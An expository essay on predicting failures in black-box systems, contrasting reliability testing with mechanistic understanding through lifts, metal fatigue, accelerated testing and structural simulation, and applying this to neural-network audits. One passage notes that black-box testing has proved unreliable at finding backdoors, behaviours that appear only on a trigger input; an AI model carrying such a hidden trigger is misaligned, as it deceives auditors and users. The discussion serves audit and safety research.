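# Predicting where a black-box system fails: reliability testing versus mechanistic understanding

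## What does it mean to predict a failure without knowing the mechanism?

Reliability testing predicts how a system will fail from how it behaves. Engineers run the system under known conditions, record what goes wrong, and infer what will go wrong later. They can do this while knowing little about the mechanism, meaning the system's internal parts and how they produce its behaviour. If they understand the mechanism well enough to derive what happens under untested conditions, they can also calculate some failures before any occur. Engineers use both methods on most machines, but the second is hard to apply to artificial neural networks, the programs at the core of current AI systems. Developers can test these networks on millions of inputs and read every number inside them, but can rarely derive the behaviour from the numbers.

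*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) restates the classical definition of reliability as the chance that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time in stated conditions. Calling a system "reliable" without these details therefore means little. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) ask for a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence, which stays valid only while the system and its conditions stay materially the same.

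### The vocabulary, using a lift

*Elevator Safety*, which Barkand wrote for the US Mine Safety and Health Administration, describes a common type of passenger lift. Steel ropes run from the car over a motor-driven wheel and down to a counterweight. The counterweight weighs as much as the car plus about 45% of its rated load, so the motor has less to lift. A brake holds the car at each floor.

A failure is wrong behaviour in operation, such as a lift stopping between floors. A fault is the defect that causes it, such as a worn door contact. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues point out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) that a fault can lie dormant until some condition activates it. For example, a brake too weak to stop a moving lift is a dormant fault as long as the motor does the stopping. They also note that a system can follow its specification and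 still do something its users find unacceptable. People may then recognise the event as a failure only after it has happened.

A failure kind, which engineers usually call a failure mode, is a distinct way of failing, such as the doors jamming or the lift car stalling or running away. The failure rate is the probability of failure per trip, hour or day under stated conditions. The failure region is the set of conditions under which the lift fails, for instance all loads above a certain weight. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the lift's operating conditions, such as how many people ride, at what hours and between which floors.

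Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions tested and the conditions met in use. An old example is the safety gear under a lift car, a set of clamps that grip the guide rails if the car falls. European standards rate it with a full load in the car and allow a deceleration of up to 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity. *Uncontrolled Overspeed* (Andrew, 2023) calculates how the same clamps affect an empty car after the ropes break. If the car has mass P and the rated load is Q, clamps that stop a full car at 1 g exert a force of 2(P + Q)g. On an empty car, that force produces a deceleration of g(P + 2Q)/P, which is 3 g when the car weighs as much as its rated load. The full-load test is sound, but a frail passenger riding alone in such a car would still undergo about three times the deceleration measured in the test.

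### How often, where, and in what way

Predicting a lift's failures can mean predicting how often it will fail, under which conditions, or in what way. Each of these predictions needs different evidence.

A log of past failures is enough to forecast how often a system will fail, even if the forecaster doesn't know how its parts work. In *Assessing lift maintenance performance of high-rise residential buildings*, Ng, Lai and colleagues (2023) found 606 fault calls in 1,096 days for 24 lifts on a Hong Kong estate, or about 0.023 per lift per day. If failures arrive independently at a steady rate λ (a Poisson process), the chance of none in a time t is e^(−λt), which is about one half for an average lift on the estate over 30 days.

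The forecast depends on how people use the lifts. Calls fell from 255 in 2018 to 196 in 2019 and 155 in 2020, and Ng and colleagues suggest better maintenance or lighter use during the pandemic as explanations. They counted calls per day, not per trip, so their data can't separate the two, although the 2019 drop came too early for the pandemic to have caused it. The number of failures also depends on whether the definition includes false alarms and calls that followed vandalism, such as a kick to a door.

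Predicting where a system will fail takes finer data than predicting how often. On the estate, the lifts that stopped at every floor drew 42% of the calls, against 33% and 25% for the lifts serving even and odd floors, so a manager knows which ones to watch. With software, a failure rate is much less help in locating failures. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, estimate a program's failure rate by drawing test inputs at random from its operational profile, and they state that finding the inputs on which it fails is a separate task, outside reliability measurement. Their method can estimate the rate well even though a successful run and a failed one may differ by only one input bit among thousands.

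Predicting how a system will fail is harder still, and lift engineers got it wrong for decades. In 1853 Elisha Otis demonstrated a device that stopped a falling car. Later engineers added a governor, which triggers clamps that stop the car when it descends too fast, and from the 1920s the American safety code required the safety devices of the day on every lift it covered. According to Barkand, the code's writers did not consider a brake failure in a lightly loaded car. About 90% of trips carry less than 45% of the rated load. On those trips the counterweight outweighs the car, so if the brake fails the car accelerates upwards, and the clamps grip only when it is descending. The governor had a switch that could react to upward overspeed, but the switch worked by applying the brake that had already failed.

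Barkand reports that at least 18 elevator cars struck the top of the shaft in one five-year period, and that some of these accidents were fatal. According to Andrew, rope failure, which Otis guarded against, almost never happens. Codes now require protection in both directions, but most existing elevators have safety gear only for downward movement, according to Elevator World's *Elevators Tend to “Fall” Upward, Too*.

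Drop tests could not have revealed the risk of an upward crash, because they only send the elevator car down. A fault log would not have helped much either. Rare kinds of failure barely change the total number of service calls, so a building manager could have forecast the next month's total quite well without foreseeing that a car would hit the roof of the shaft.

### What a mechanism adds

John Wentworth's essay *Gears vs Behavior* uses an imaginary gearbox, with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other, to explain the difference between the two ways of predicting. Hundreds of teams fit statistical models to a huge dataset of crank and wheel positions, and the best model predicts the wheel's position very accurately. That model has no gears, meaning that it doesn't show what is inside the box. A box with three gears and a box with five can turn the wheel identically, in which case no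 amount of data on crank and wheel positions is enough to tell them apart.

A gears-level model, in Wentworth's usage, describes a system's internal workings in a way that someone can check separately from its behaviour. This helps when conditions change. If somebody uses a motor to turn the crank faster than any hand could, or throws a switch on the lid that nobody has thrown before, the statistical model has no data for the new condition, but a person who has seen the gears can still work out what will happen.

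This kind of reasoning works for the runaway lift. If the load is a fraction x of the rated load Q, the counterweight outweighs the loaded car by (0.45 − x)Q, so a car with no brake rises when x is below 0.45 and sinks when it is above. Ignoring friction and the inertia of the machinery, an empty car of weight Q accelerates upwards at 0.45g/2.45, or about 0.18g. It passes 2.5 metres per second, the rated speed of the faster lifts on the Hong Kong estate, in under 1.5 seconds. An engineer can calculate this without letting a lift run away, and can check the premises with a weighing scale.

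The code writers of the 1920s also knew this physics but still missed the upward crash. An engineer who knows a mechanism can derive the outcome of a case, but only if someone thinks to consider that case.

Given enough prior knowledge, a system's behaviour can also reveal something about its internals. Wentworth cites the astronomer Rudolf Wolf, who rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times in the nineteenth century. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes combined Wolf's counts with knowledge of how dice are made and concluded that the white die was slightly short along the axis from the 3 to the 4. Anyone who found the die could test this with calipers. Wentworth also grants that purely behavioural models predict very well when data are plentiful and neither the system nor its conditions change.

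### Neural networks, and who can see inside them

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another, mostly by multiplying and adding. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) uses a small one that recognises handwritten digits. Its 784 inputs are the brightness values of a 28-by-28 image. Each of 32 units multiplies each input by a separate number, called a weight, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A second layer of 32 units does the same to the output of the first, and ten final units give a score for each digit. The network has about 26,000 weights, ordinarily set by an automatic procedure called training. Training starts from random values, runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, then repeats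 the process many times. After training on 60,000 images, a network of this shape classifies 96.7% of 10,000 new ones correctly. These small adjustments can change behaviour abruptly. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026), the accuracy of a small classifier of satellite photographs jumped from 35.6% to 76.6% between the third update and the fourth.

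The developers write the training procedure and choose the examples, but they do not write a rule for what makes a 9, and nobody has a good one. Goworek and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, a leading language model (a large network trained on text), to write the digit network's weights directly, without access to the images, and the results averaged about 50%. In practice, the labelled examples stand in for a specification, but they cover almost none of the roughly 10^1888 images possible with 256 shades of grey per pixel. For nearly all of those images, nobody has decided what the right output would be. With networks, people therefore routinely recognise a failure only once they see it, a case that Avižienis and colleagues allowed for.

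Testers differ in how much of a network they can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the levels of access as follows.

- Black-box access: the tester chooses inputs and observes outputs, like a passenger pressing the buttons of a lift.
- Grey-box access: the tester also sees some internals, such as the probabilities behind an output or the activations, which are the intermediate numbers that the units produce on a given input.
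- White-box access: the tester sees everything, including the weights and the gradients (how the output would shift if each weight changed slightly), and may retrain the network.

The terms for levels of access are not used uniformly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for a company that has the logs and prompts of a system it bought, but not the weights. Outsiders who examine the most advanced models often get only black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that this access is at the developer's discretion.

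### Access without understanding

Having full access to a lift is nearly the same as understanding it, since an engineer who has the drawings can find the mass of the counterweight. But someone can have full access to a trained network without understanding it. Two experiments by Goworek and colleagues show how access and understanding differ.

In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra wrote a network to play Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero. The researchers gave two language models the weights and the rules of the game, but did not let them run the network. Each model translated the network into an ordinary program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. In the other experiment, the researchers trained networks on three new games in the usual way and showed Astra the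 weights. Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked, such as which action did what. The models had every weight in both experiments, but Astra had written the Breakout network by encoding a plan, whereas the trained networks had no such plan to recover.

Ahmed found a similar pattern when another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the weights of image networks with about 125,000 weights each. The model was good at local arithmetic and inferred from stored statistics that one network had stopped after about three training steps, but it mistook a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy for one that classified animals. These were mostly single runs, and the model could not run the networks, so the results show the limits of reading weights alone, not what researchers with better tools can extract. *Interpreting Language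 Model Parameters* (2026) presents one such tool, which splits a language model's weights into simpler parts, but acknowledges that these models use algorithms nobody yet knows how to design. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes how small differences in the starting weights or the data can change the outcome of training in ways that are hard to anticipate, and attributes this opacity to complexity rather than lack of access.

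### Two intuitions about testing

People who trust testing can point to machines such as the emergency brake that clamps a lift's ropes. To evaluate one, Barkand's agency had a computer apply it 146,836 times over about two months, in frost and summer heat. The engineers then took it apart and found very little wear, without needing a theory of how gaskets age. A test also exercises the whole system, including interactions no one thought to model, and it measures what users care about. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, apply this view to language models. They consider current methods for reading belief-like states from a network's internals too fragile to settle anything alone, and want severe behavioural tests across many contexts as the foundation, with mechanistic tools built in.

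The opposite intuition is that a test covers only the conditions in which it was run, and the rope brake illustrates this too. The ropes stood still throughout those 146,836 applications, and the brake was a smaller model than the one on the mine's lift. The figure is good evidence about wear but weak evidence about how firmly the brake grips a moving rope. Barkand's agency also tested the control circuit separately, feeding it simulated signals to check that no single undetected fault could disable the brake. The engineers could choose that test because they knew what the parts were. Casper and colleagues argue that a black-box tester of an AI system has to guess which inputs matter, because there are far too many to try. They also argue that such testing has proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

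## How did engineers forecast wear and breakage before they understood them?

Barkand's agency could measure the wear on a rope brake without a theory of how gaskets age. Nineteenth-century engineers worked in much the same way on a more dangerous problem. Axles, engine parts and pumps kept breaking under loads that they had already carried many times. Engineers call it fatigue when repeated loading breaks a part that could easily bear the load once. The fractures puzzled people because the metal did not visibly bend or stretch before it broke (Schijve, 2003, *Fatigue of structures and materials in the 20th century*). Some thought that repeated loading had turned fibrous iron into brittle crystals.

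### Curves from broken samples

The German engineer August Wöhler studied railway axles by repeatedly loading samples at a fixed stress (force per unit area) and counting the cycles until each one broke. Sendeckyj (2001), in *Constant life diagrams*, reports that Wöhler stated a law in 1870 that repeated stresses can break a part even if none of them would break it in a single pull, and that the wider the swing between the lowest and highest stress, the lower the peak stress needed to break it. Smith and Hillmansen (2004), in *A brief historical overview of the fatigue of railway axles*, call the result of this early research a "phenomenological understanding", meaning that engineers knew the pattern of breakage but not its cause.

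Plotting the stress amplitude S (half the swing) against the number of cycles to failure N gives an S-N curve, also known as a Wöhler curve. On logarithmic scales much of the curve is close to a straight line, which is Basquin's law:

S = A·N^(−b)

Engineers fit the constants A and b to data from the broken samples. If b is 0.1, for example, a part's life is proportional to 1/S¹⁰, so cutting the stress S by 10% makes the part last almost three times as long.

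An engineer can use such a curve to predict how long a typical sample will last at a stress between the tested ones, but not how long any one axle will last. The curve marks the number of cycles at which, for instance, half the samples have broken, and it holds for only one mean stress, according to the engineering website tec-science. It also does not show where a crack will start.

At low stresses the curve flattens towards a fatigue limit, below which samples seem to last forever. But testers have to stop at some point, and Schijve warns that a stress at which nothing has broken after ten million cycles may not be a true limit. An axle goes through one bending cycle per turn, so with wheels one metre across it reaches ten million cycles after only about 31,000 kilometres.

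Bridge engineers had to account for both the steady stress from a bridge's own weight and the varying stress from trains. One of them, Gerber, fitted a parabola to Wöhler's results, and the Bavarian government adopted his specifications in 1872. Gerber's rule allows a stress amplitude of S₀[1 − (M/U)²], where M is the steady (mean) stress, S₀ is the safe amplitude when M is zero, and U is the stress that breaks the metal in a single pull. Haigh showed in 1917 that a straight line, S₀(1 − M/U), could also represent such data. The two rules agree when M is zero and when M equals U, but when M is half of U, Gerber's allows 75% of S₀ and Haigh's allows 50%. The parabola matched the early data, but Sendeckyj reports that later data showed it erred on the unsafe side.

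Other bridge designers doubted Wöhler's tests and, Sendeckyj infers, did not believe in fatigue. They assumed that a load strains metal twice as much when applied suddenly, so they required the lowest stress plus twice the swing to stay below U. This formula also fitted Wöhler's data, and in an 1899 comparison it did better than a formula derived from those data. Engineers still use a diagram descended from it, although its theory concerned sudden loads and the axles broke from repeated ones. The formula's good fit was therefore weak evidence that the theory behind it was right.

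### What the microscope added

In 1903, more than thirty years after Wöhler stated his law, Ewing and Humfrey examined fatigued metal under a microscope. They found that fatigue begins as tiny cracks in slip bands, narrow zones where layers of atoms slide over one another as the load alternates. Later researchers found that the sliding does damage because each slip exposes fresh metal at the surface. This metal oxidises almost at once, so the layers cannot slide back exactly as they were.

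This explains some things that an S-N curve leaves out. Fatigue cracks usually start at the surface. At low stresses, a crack can take most of a part's life to form, so scratches and surface treatments strongly affect how long the part lasts. They matter much less at very high stresses, because the surface deforms anyway. An engineer with only the curve for one surface finish could not have derived the curve for another.

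Knowing about cracks also let engineers predict how fast they would grow. In 1961 Paris, Gomez and Anderson related a crack's growth per load cycle, da/dN, to the range of stress at its tip, ΔK, which rises with the load and with the square root of the crack's length. This work led to the law da/dN = C(ΔK)^m. An inspector who finds a crack in an aircraft part can use the law to estimate how many more flights the part will survive.

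Even so, the constants C and m come from fitting test results, and Schijve notes that they are hard to relate to any physical property of the metal. Engineers knew by 1975 that cracks caused the failures, but that year Pearson found that small surface cracks grew much faster than large ones at similar values of ΔK, so a formula fitted to large cracks underestimated the growth of small ones. John Mann, who compiled bibliographies of fatigue research, arrived at about 100,000 references for the twentieth century, against fewer than 100 for the nineteenth. Schijve, who cites these figures, does not consider the problem fully solved.

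### Early failures, chance failures and wear-out

Identical parts under identical loads still fail at different times, so a forecast needs a distribution of lifetimes. The most widely known one comes from *A Statistical Distribution Function of Wide Applicability* (Weibull, 1951), which starts with the example of a chain that breaks if any link breaks. If each link has a probability P of breaking under some load, a chain of n links breaks with probability 1 − (1 − P)^n. With P at 1%, a chain of 100 links breaks about 63% of the time.

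Weibull wrote the survival probability of one link as e^(−φ), so that of the chain is e^(−nφ). The quantity φ must not fall as the load rises, and he chose about the simplest function that qualifies, a power. For lifetimes, in the version that engineers now use most, the share of parts that have failed by time t is

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β]

The scale η is the time by which 63.2% of the parts have failed, for any β. The failure rate of the surviving parts at age t is proportional to t^(β−1), so the shape β determines how that rate changes with age.

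- If β is below 1, the rate falls with age. This is typical of a batch in which some parts have manufacturing defects and fail early.
- If β is 1, the rate is constant and age makes no difference. This is the steady Poisson process that gave the forecast for the Hong Kong lifts.
- If β is above 1, the rate rises with age, as it does for parts that wear out.

In a worked example on the maths website MathPages, β is 0.609 and η is 4.14 million hours. By the formula, about 2.5% of the units fail within the first 10,000 hours. With the same η and a constant failure rate, only about 0.24% would fail by then. A manufacturer who assumed a constant rate would therefore expect about a tenth of the early warranty claims it would actually receive.

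The shape parameter, β, also guides maintenance. Minitab's *Weibull distribution in reliability analysis*, a guide from a statistical software company, uses the distribution to estimate what percentage of fuses will fail during an eight-hour trial run at the factory and when engines need servicing before they wear out. Replacing old parts on a schedule makes sense if β is above 1. It achieves nothing if β is 1, and it causes more failures if β is below 1, because each new part brings back the risk of an early failure.

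However, β does not identify a mechanism, since corrosion and fatigue can both give a value of 2. Weibull thought it "utterly hopeless" to look for a theoretical basis for the distribution of properties such as the strength of machine parts. He advised choosing a simple function, testing it and keeping it until a better one turned up. He fitted his own to the fatigue life of a steel, the heights of British men and the breadth of beans. The function does have some theoretical basis where a part fails at the weakest of many similar points, as in the chain he started with.

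### Using heat to save time

Many products last too long for engineers to wait for them to fail. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) describes satellite components that must work for 10 or 15 years, though engineers may have only eight months to test them. The simplest remedy is to use the product more often during the test. One washing-machine bearing has a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week, and at 16 loads a day it reaches the same number of loads in about 10 months. This works only if the faster pace does not change the number of loads the bearing survives. A toaster, for example, needs time to cool between slices so that the test does not include the effects of heat that would not build up in normal use.

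A satellite component may already run all day, so engineers have to speed up its ageing instead, often with heat. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a failure kind that heat speeds up, such as one that results from a slow chemical reaction.
2. Run groups of parts at several temperatures, most of them above normal, and record when each part fails.
3. Fit a life distribution to each group. Engineers commonly assume that heat divides every lifetime by the same factor, which leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged.
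4. Plot the logarithm of the typical life against 1/T, where T is the temperature in kelvins. The points should lie near a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the normal temperature and read off the life there.

The line is straight if the reaction follows a relationship that Svante Arrhenius found in the late nineteenth century, in which the rate is proportional to exp(−Ea/kT). The constant k is Boltzmann's constant, about 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Ea is the activation energy, the minimum energy that the reaction needs in order to happen. Dividing the rate in the test by the rate in use gives the acceleration factor:

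AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

In one test that Escobar and Meeker describe, engineers wanted to know how long an electronic device would last at 10°C. None of the 30 units tested at that temperature failed, compared with 10 of 100 at 40°C, 9 of 20 at 60°C and 14 of 15 at 80°C. The forecast for 10°C therefore depended on the failures at higher temperatures and on the line fitted to them.

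The result is very sensitive to Ea. Suppose a part runs at 55°C in use (328.15 K) and engineers test it at 125°C (398.15 K). The difference between 1/T_use and 1/T_stress, divided by k, is about 6.22 per eV. If Ea is 0.7 eV, AF is e^4.35, or about 78, and 1,000 hours of testing represent about 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years. If Ea is 0.3 eV, AF is e^1.87, or about 6.5, and the same 1,000 hours represent about 6,500 hours, or nine months. Engineers can't tell from a test at 125°C alone which estimate is right.

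The activation energy, Ea, is specific to one reaction and therefore to one mechanism. Engineers can estimate it from tests at several temperatures, but only if the same mechanism controls degradation at all of them and at the normal operating temperature. Most parts degrade through several reactions at once, so Escobar and Meeker prefer the term "quasi-activation energy". They also say that engineers can seldom verify completely that one step controls the whole process.

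A high-temperature test can mislead engineers when a part has two failure mechanisms. Suppose the first has an activation energy of 0.7 eV and destroys the part after 1,000 hours at 125°C, while the second has an activation energy of 0.3 eV and would take 5,000 hours. Every part in the test fails by the first mechanism, so the second doesn't appear in the test data. At 55°C, the first would take about 78,000 hours but the second only about 32,000, so the second would destroy the part first. Engineers who extrapolated from the test would overestimate the part's life by a factor of 2.4 and expect the wrong kind of failure.

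According to Escobar and Meeker, the reliability engineer R. A. Evans considered acceleration factors of about 10 reasonable but said that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination". In practice, engineers use larger ones. One of Escobar and Meeker's examples, a fault in the metal layer of an electronic device, has a factor of 491.

### When the test causes the failure

Too much stress can also cause a kind of failure that never occurs in use. Solder weakens slowly over years at normal temperatures, but it melts in a hot enough oven. It would never melt at normal temperatures, so the time it takes to melt in the oven can't be used to estimate how long it will last in use.

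Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two levels of current. The engineers counted a diode as failed when its brightness fell to 60% of its starting value. None fell that far during the test, so they extrapolated each diode's decline. At the harshest setting, 130°C and 40 milliamperes, a new kind of failure appeared. Including those diodes in the calculation gave physically impossible lifetimes for normal use, and the engineers eventually left them out. They were lucky that the answer was absurd, because an error of only a factor of two would have been much easier to miss.

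Some overstress tests are meant to find weak points in a design rather than forecast a lifetime. In a highly accelerated life test, engineers shake, heat and cool a product until something breaks. They then have to study each breakage and decide whether it could happen in normal use, a question that also arises after stress tests on AI systems. Escobar and Meeker cite a company that spent heavily to remove a kind of failure that only the test could produce. To avoid this mistake, engineers need to know something about how the part failed, not just that it broke.

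### The dispute over MIL-HDBK-217

The US military tried to do without that knowledge on a large scale. Its handbook MIL-HDBK-217 gave engineers a way to predict how often electronic equipment would fail before anyone had built it. Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, trace it back to wartime efforts to deal with unreliable electronic tubes. A 1965 edition gave one constant rate, 0.4 failures per million hours, for every integrated circuit made on a single chip. Later editions started from a base rate for each type of part, which statisticians had fitted to past failure counts, and multiplied it by adjustment factors. For one common type of transistor the formula was

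λp = λb·πT·πR·πS·πQ·πE

where λb is the base rate and the π factors adjust it for temperature, power rating, voltage, quality and environment. Engineers added up the rates of all the parts, and the inverse of the total was the predicted mean time between failures.

Peter and colleagues first object to the constant failure rate, which amounts to fixing β at 1. Test data from around 1960 already showed electronic systems failing less often as they aged, but supporters of the method dismissed the results as anomalies. The critics' other main objection is that the handbook does not account for failure mechanisms. Its formulas merge the temperature effects of different mechanisms, although each has its own activation energy. They also have no input for repeated heating and cooling, which cracks solder joints. The formulas could also be badly wrong outside the range of the data used to build them.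 When engineers extended a model for 4K memory chips to 64K chips, it gave a mean time between failures of 13 seconds.

The handbook's predictions were often far from measured results. Peter and colleagues list 14 commercial and aviation products whose measured times between failures ranged from about half the predicted time to 12 times as long. In a survey of US defence systems, most predictions were instead too high, exceeding demonstrated results by factors of 1.2 to 218.

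Critics of the handbook favour an approach called physics of failure. Engineers identify each way a part could fail, model the process behind it, and calculate the time to failure from the part's materials, shape and expected loads. In the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), an expert panel called the handbook and its descendants "invalid and inaccurate" and recommended physics of failure instead. The panel had ties to the critics. Its report includes the critique as an appendix, and *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"* (Fries, Cherry and colleagues, 2015) lists Pecht among the panel's members. Meeker was also a member.

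The handbook's defenders made more modest claims for it than the ones its critics attacked. One of them, Morris, conceded in 1990 that it was not intended to predict reliability in the field and did not do so very well "in an absolute sense". It may still be good enough for comparing designs, and a 1987 test of army radios from nine vendors is a fair trial of this idea. Vendor E's radio was predicted to run 2,000 hours between failures and ran 51, while vendor F's was predicted to run 2,304 and ran 6,903. Across all nine, the correlation between predicted and observed rankings was about 0.54. The predictions may have carried some information about which radio was better, but with only nine radios, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

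A stronger argument for the method was convenience, since it needs little more than a list of parts and their operating conditions and works before a prototype exists. In a 2008 survey by a US Navy centre, 80% of respondents still used it. Others tried to repair the method. *New Reliability Prediction Methodology Incorporates Field and Test Experience* (Nicholls, 2007) presents a successor called 217Plus that lets engineers update a prediction with their own field and test data. Nicholls worked for the centre that developed 217Plus. Peter and colleagues reply that it still relies on constant failure rates and does not deal adequately with failure mechanisms.

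Physics of failure has its own weaknesses, some of which Peter and colleagues admit. Engineers need to know what loads a device will meet, and often don't. The models have to be calibrated with accelerated tests, and it is difficult to combine models of many kinds of failure into one forecast for a whole system. Parts caused only 22% of failures in one survey of electronic systems and 16% in another. Much of the rest came from design, manufacturing, software and management, and a better model of how a transistor ages can't predict a software fault. Peter and colleagues compare handbook predictions with field results in detail but don't do the same for physics of failure, so their case against the handbook is much stronger than their case that physics of failure predicts failure rates well.

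### How black-box was it?

Of these methods, fitting a Weibull distribution requires the least knowledge of what is inside a part. It takes only a list of failure times, and the result is good enough for stocking spares or setting a warranty, as long as the next batch of parts is similar to the last and is used under similar conditions.

To predict failures under conditions they had not tested, engineers needed more than failure times. Escobar and Meeker think detailed physical and chemical knowledge best justifies extrapolating, but they acknowledge that engineers often lack it and rely on experience with similar parts. Such experience can be very good evidence. Arrhenius found his relationship from observations, and the physical theory came later. The relationship has such a long record with motor insulation that, according to the statistician Wayne Nelson, engineers whose data don't fit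 it should suspect the data. This is still knowledge of behaviour rather than mechanism, but it applies to the next motor only because the insulation breaks down in the same way.

Experience becomes less useful when the parts change. MIL-HDBK-217 was last revised in 1995, when the features on a typical chip were about 500 nanometres across. By the 2015 critique, they had shrunk to 22 nanometres, and some common components were newer than the handbook. Engineers used the failure rate of the closest older part, but they couldn't tell from the failure counts whether the new part failed for the same reasons.

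Even Wöhler used some knowledge of how an axle works, rather than treating it as a black box. He didn't know about slip bands, but he knew that an axle is metal and bends as it turns, so he varied the stress and counted the cycles. Classical engineers measured failure from the outside, but they used what they knew about a product's internal workings to decide what to test and how far to trust the result. They relied on that knowledge most when predicting how a product would fail. Escobar and Meeker assign the job of listing the ways a new product could fail to engineers and scientists who understand its physics and chemistry, not to the statisticians who plan the tests and analyse the data.

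## How do engineers map the conditions under which a system fails?

An S-N curve relates a part's life to one quantity, the stress on it. Many structures and machines fail because of a combination of conditions, such as a weak beam and a heavy snowfall, so engineers have to map the failure region across all of them at once. In simple cases they can draw its boundary exactly. More often they have only a simulator that runs one set of conditions at a time, and must infer the region from the results.

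### Strength against load

Structural engineers describe failure with a limit-state function, g(x), where x stands for all the uncertain quantities. The function is positive where the structure holds and negative where it fails, so the boundary of the failure region is where g(x) = 0. For a steel bar carrying a load, g is the bar's strength R minus the load S.

Suppose the strength has a mean of 500 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 50, the load has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 30, and the two are independent and normally distributed. TU Delft's *Limit State Function*, a textbook chapter, explains how to solve such cases. The difference g is also normally distributed, with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of √(50² + 30²), or about 58.3. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the reliability index β, and β gives the probability of failure:

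β = 200/58.3 ≈ 3.43

P(failure) = Φ(−β) ≈ 0.0003

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. About one bar in 3,300 fails.

On a chart with strength (R) on one axis and load (S) on the other, the failure region is the side of the line R = S where load exceeds strength. The most likely point on that line is where both equal about 353. There, strength is 2.9 standard deviations below its mean, while load is only 1.8 above its own. A typical failure therefore involves a very weak bar under a moderately heavy load, so engineers can improve reliability more by making strength less variable than by doing the same for load. Reducing the standard deviation of strength from 50 to 40 makes failure almost ten times less likely, compared with three times for reducing that of load from 30 to 20.

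The result also depends heavily on the assumed distributions. If the standard deviation of the strength is really 60, the failure probability is 0.0014, almost five times as high. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, adds that the extremes of a distribution, where failures happen, often seem to follow a different curve from its centre.

### Why random sampling is costly

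For a tall building in an earthquake, engineers have no simple formula for g, so they compute the building's response with a detailed simulation. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) reports that such a problem can have around a thousand inputs, for example when the load at each moment is a separate input. Engineers can't try every combination, because even two values per input would give 2^1000 combinations.

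The simplest alternative is the Monte Carlo method. Engineers draw N sets of conditions at random from their distributions, run the simulation on each, and estimate the failure probability p as the share of runs that fail. The accuracy doesn't depend on the number of input variables. If p is small, the typical relative error is about 1/√(Np), so an error of 10% requires N = 100/p runs. Estimating a probability of one in ten thousand this accurately takes a million runs, and one in a million takes 100 million. At half a minute per run, 100 million runs take about 95 years of computing.

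With plain sampling, nearly all of the effort goes into runs that don't fail. In a TU Delft example, a steel rod had a failure probability of about 7.1 in a million, and two million samples produced 16 failures, for an estimate of 8 in a million. Plain sampling records only whether each run failed, and *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces* (2023) treats methods limited to this yes-or-no information as a separate group. Engineers can do much better if they also know roughly where the failures are or how close each run came to failing.

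### Importance sampling

If engineers know roughly where a system fails, they can deliberately take more samples there and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. They draw conditions from a distribution q that favours failure, instead of the true distribution f, and count each failure as f(x)/q(x) of a failure:

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × the sum of f(x)/q(x) over the samples that fail

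For the steel bar, a good choice of q moves both means to 353 and keeps the standard deviations the same. Half of the samples then fail, but each failure gets a small weight. A failure at R = S = 353 counts as about 0.003 of a failure, because that pair is about 0.003 times as likely under the true distribution as under q. With this q, about 400 samples bring the typical error down to 10%, compared with about 330,000 for plain sampling.

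The method works this well because the engineer already knew the most likely point of failure. If the bar could also fail in a very different way, such as under a sudden twist, samples concentrated around 353 would probably miss it, and the estimate would look precise but be too low.

### Subset simulation

Au and Beck (2001), in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, proposed a method that locates the failure region on its own by breaking one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. For example, a building's roof must sway by half a metre before it can sway by a metre, so the chance of a one-metre sway is the chance of a half-metre sway multiplied by the chance that a half-metre sway reaches one metre. According to OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, a guide to a statistical software package, the idea dates back to Kahn and Harris's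 1951 work on neutrons.

In the version Zuev describes, with 1,000 samples per stage, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the simulation on 1,000 random sets of conditions and rank the results by how close they came to failure.
2. Keep the worst 100 and set a threshold just below them. The chance of passing this threshold is about one tenth.
3. Starting from each of the 100, make a series of small random changes to the conditions, favouring values that are common in use. Keep a change if the result is still past the threshold, and otherwise repeat the previous conditions. This yields 900 more samples, all past the threshold.
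4. Rank the 1,000 samples again, keep the worst 100, and set a stricter threshold.
5. Stop when at least a tenth of the samples are actual failures, and multiply the probabilities of all the stages.

A failure probability of one in a million then becomes a product of six probabilities of one tenth:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

The first stage takes 1,000 samples and each of the other five takes 900 new ones, for a total of 5,500. Zuev tested the method on a simple problem with a known failure probability of one in ten billion. The method used 9,100 samples and estimated the probability at 1.58 in ten billion, which is 58% too high. Plain sampling would need about 40 billion runs to reduce its typical error to 50%.

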